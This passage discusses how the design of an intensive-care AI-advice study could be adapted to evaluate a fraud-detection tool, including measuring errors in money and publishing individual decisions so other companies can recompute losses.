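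Parts of the intensive-care design could carry over to a fraud study. Researchers could keep the first answer, the group that sees advice without explanations, and the separate results for right and wrong advice. They would have to replace the nurses and the ranking, use a realistic share of fraudulent payments, and measure errors in money instead of places in a queue. In a final trial, they might also have to drop the first answer to match the analysts' normal work.

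Money is the hardest part to standardise. One company may lose three times a payment's value when it misses a fraud, and another only the value itself, so the same decisions could mean that the list reduces losses at one company and increases them at the other. Researchers can reduce this problem by publishing the individual decisions, as far as privacy allows, along with the total. Sperrle and colleagues ask for this kind of openness so that others can repeat and extend a study. With the fraud tool's decisions, a second company could also recalculate the losses using its own costs before paying for an experiment.
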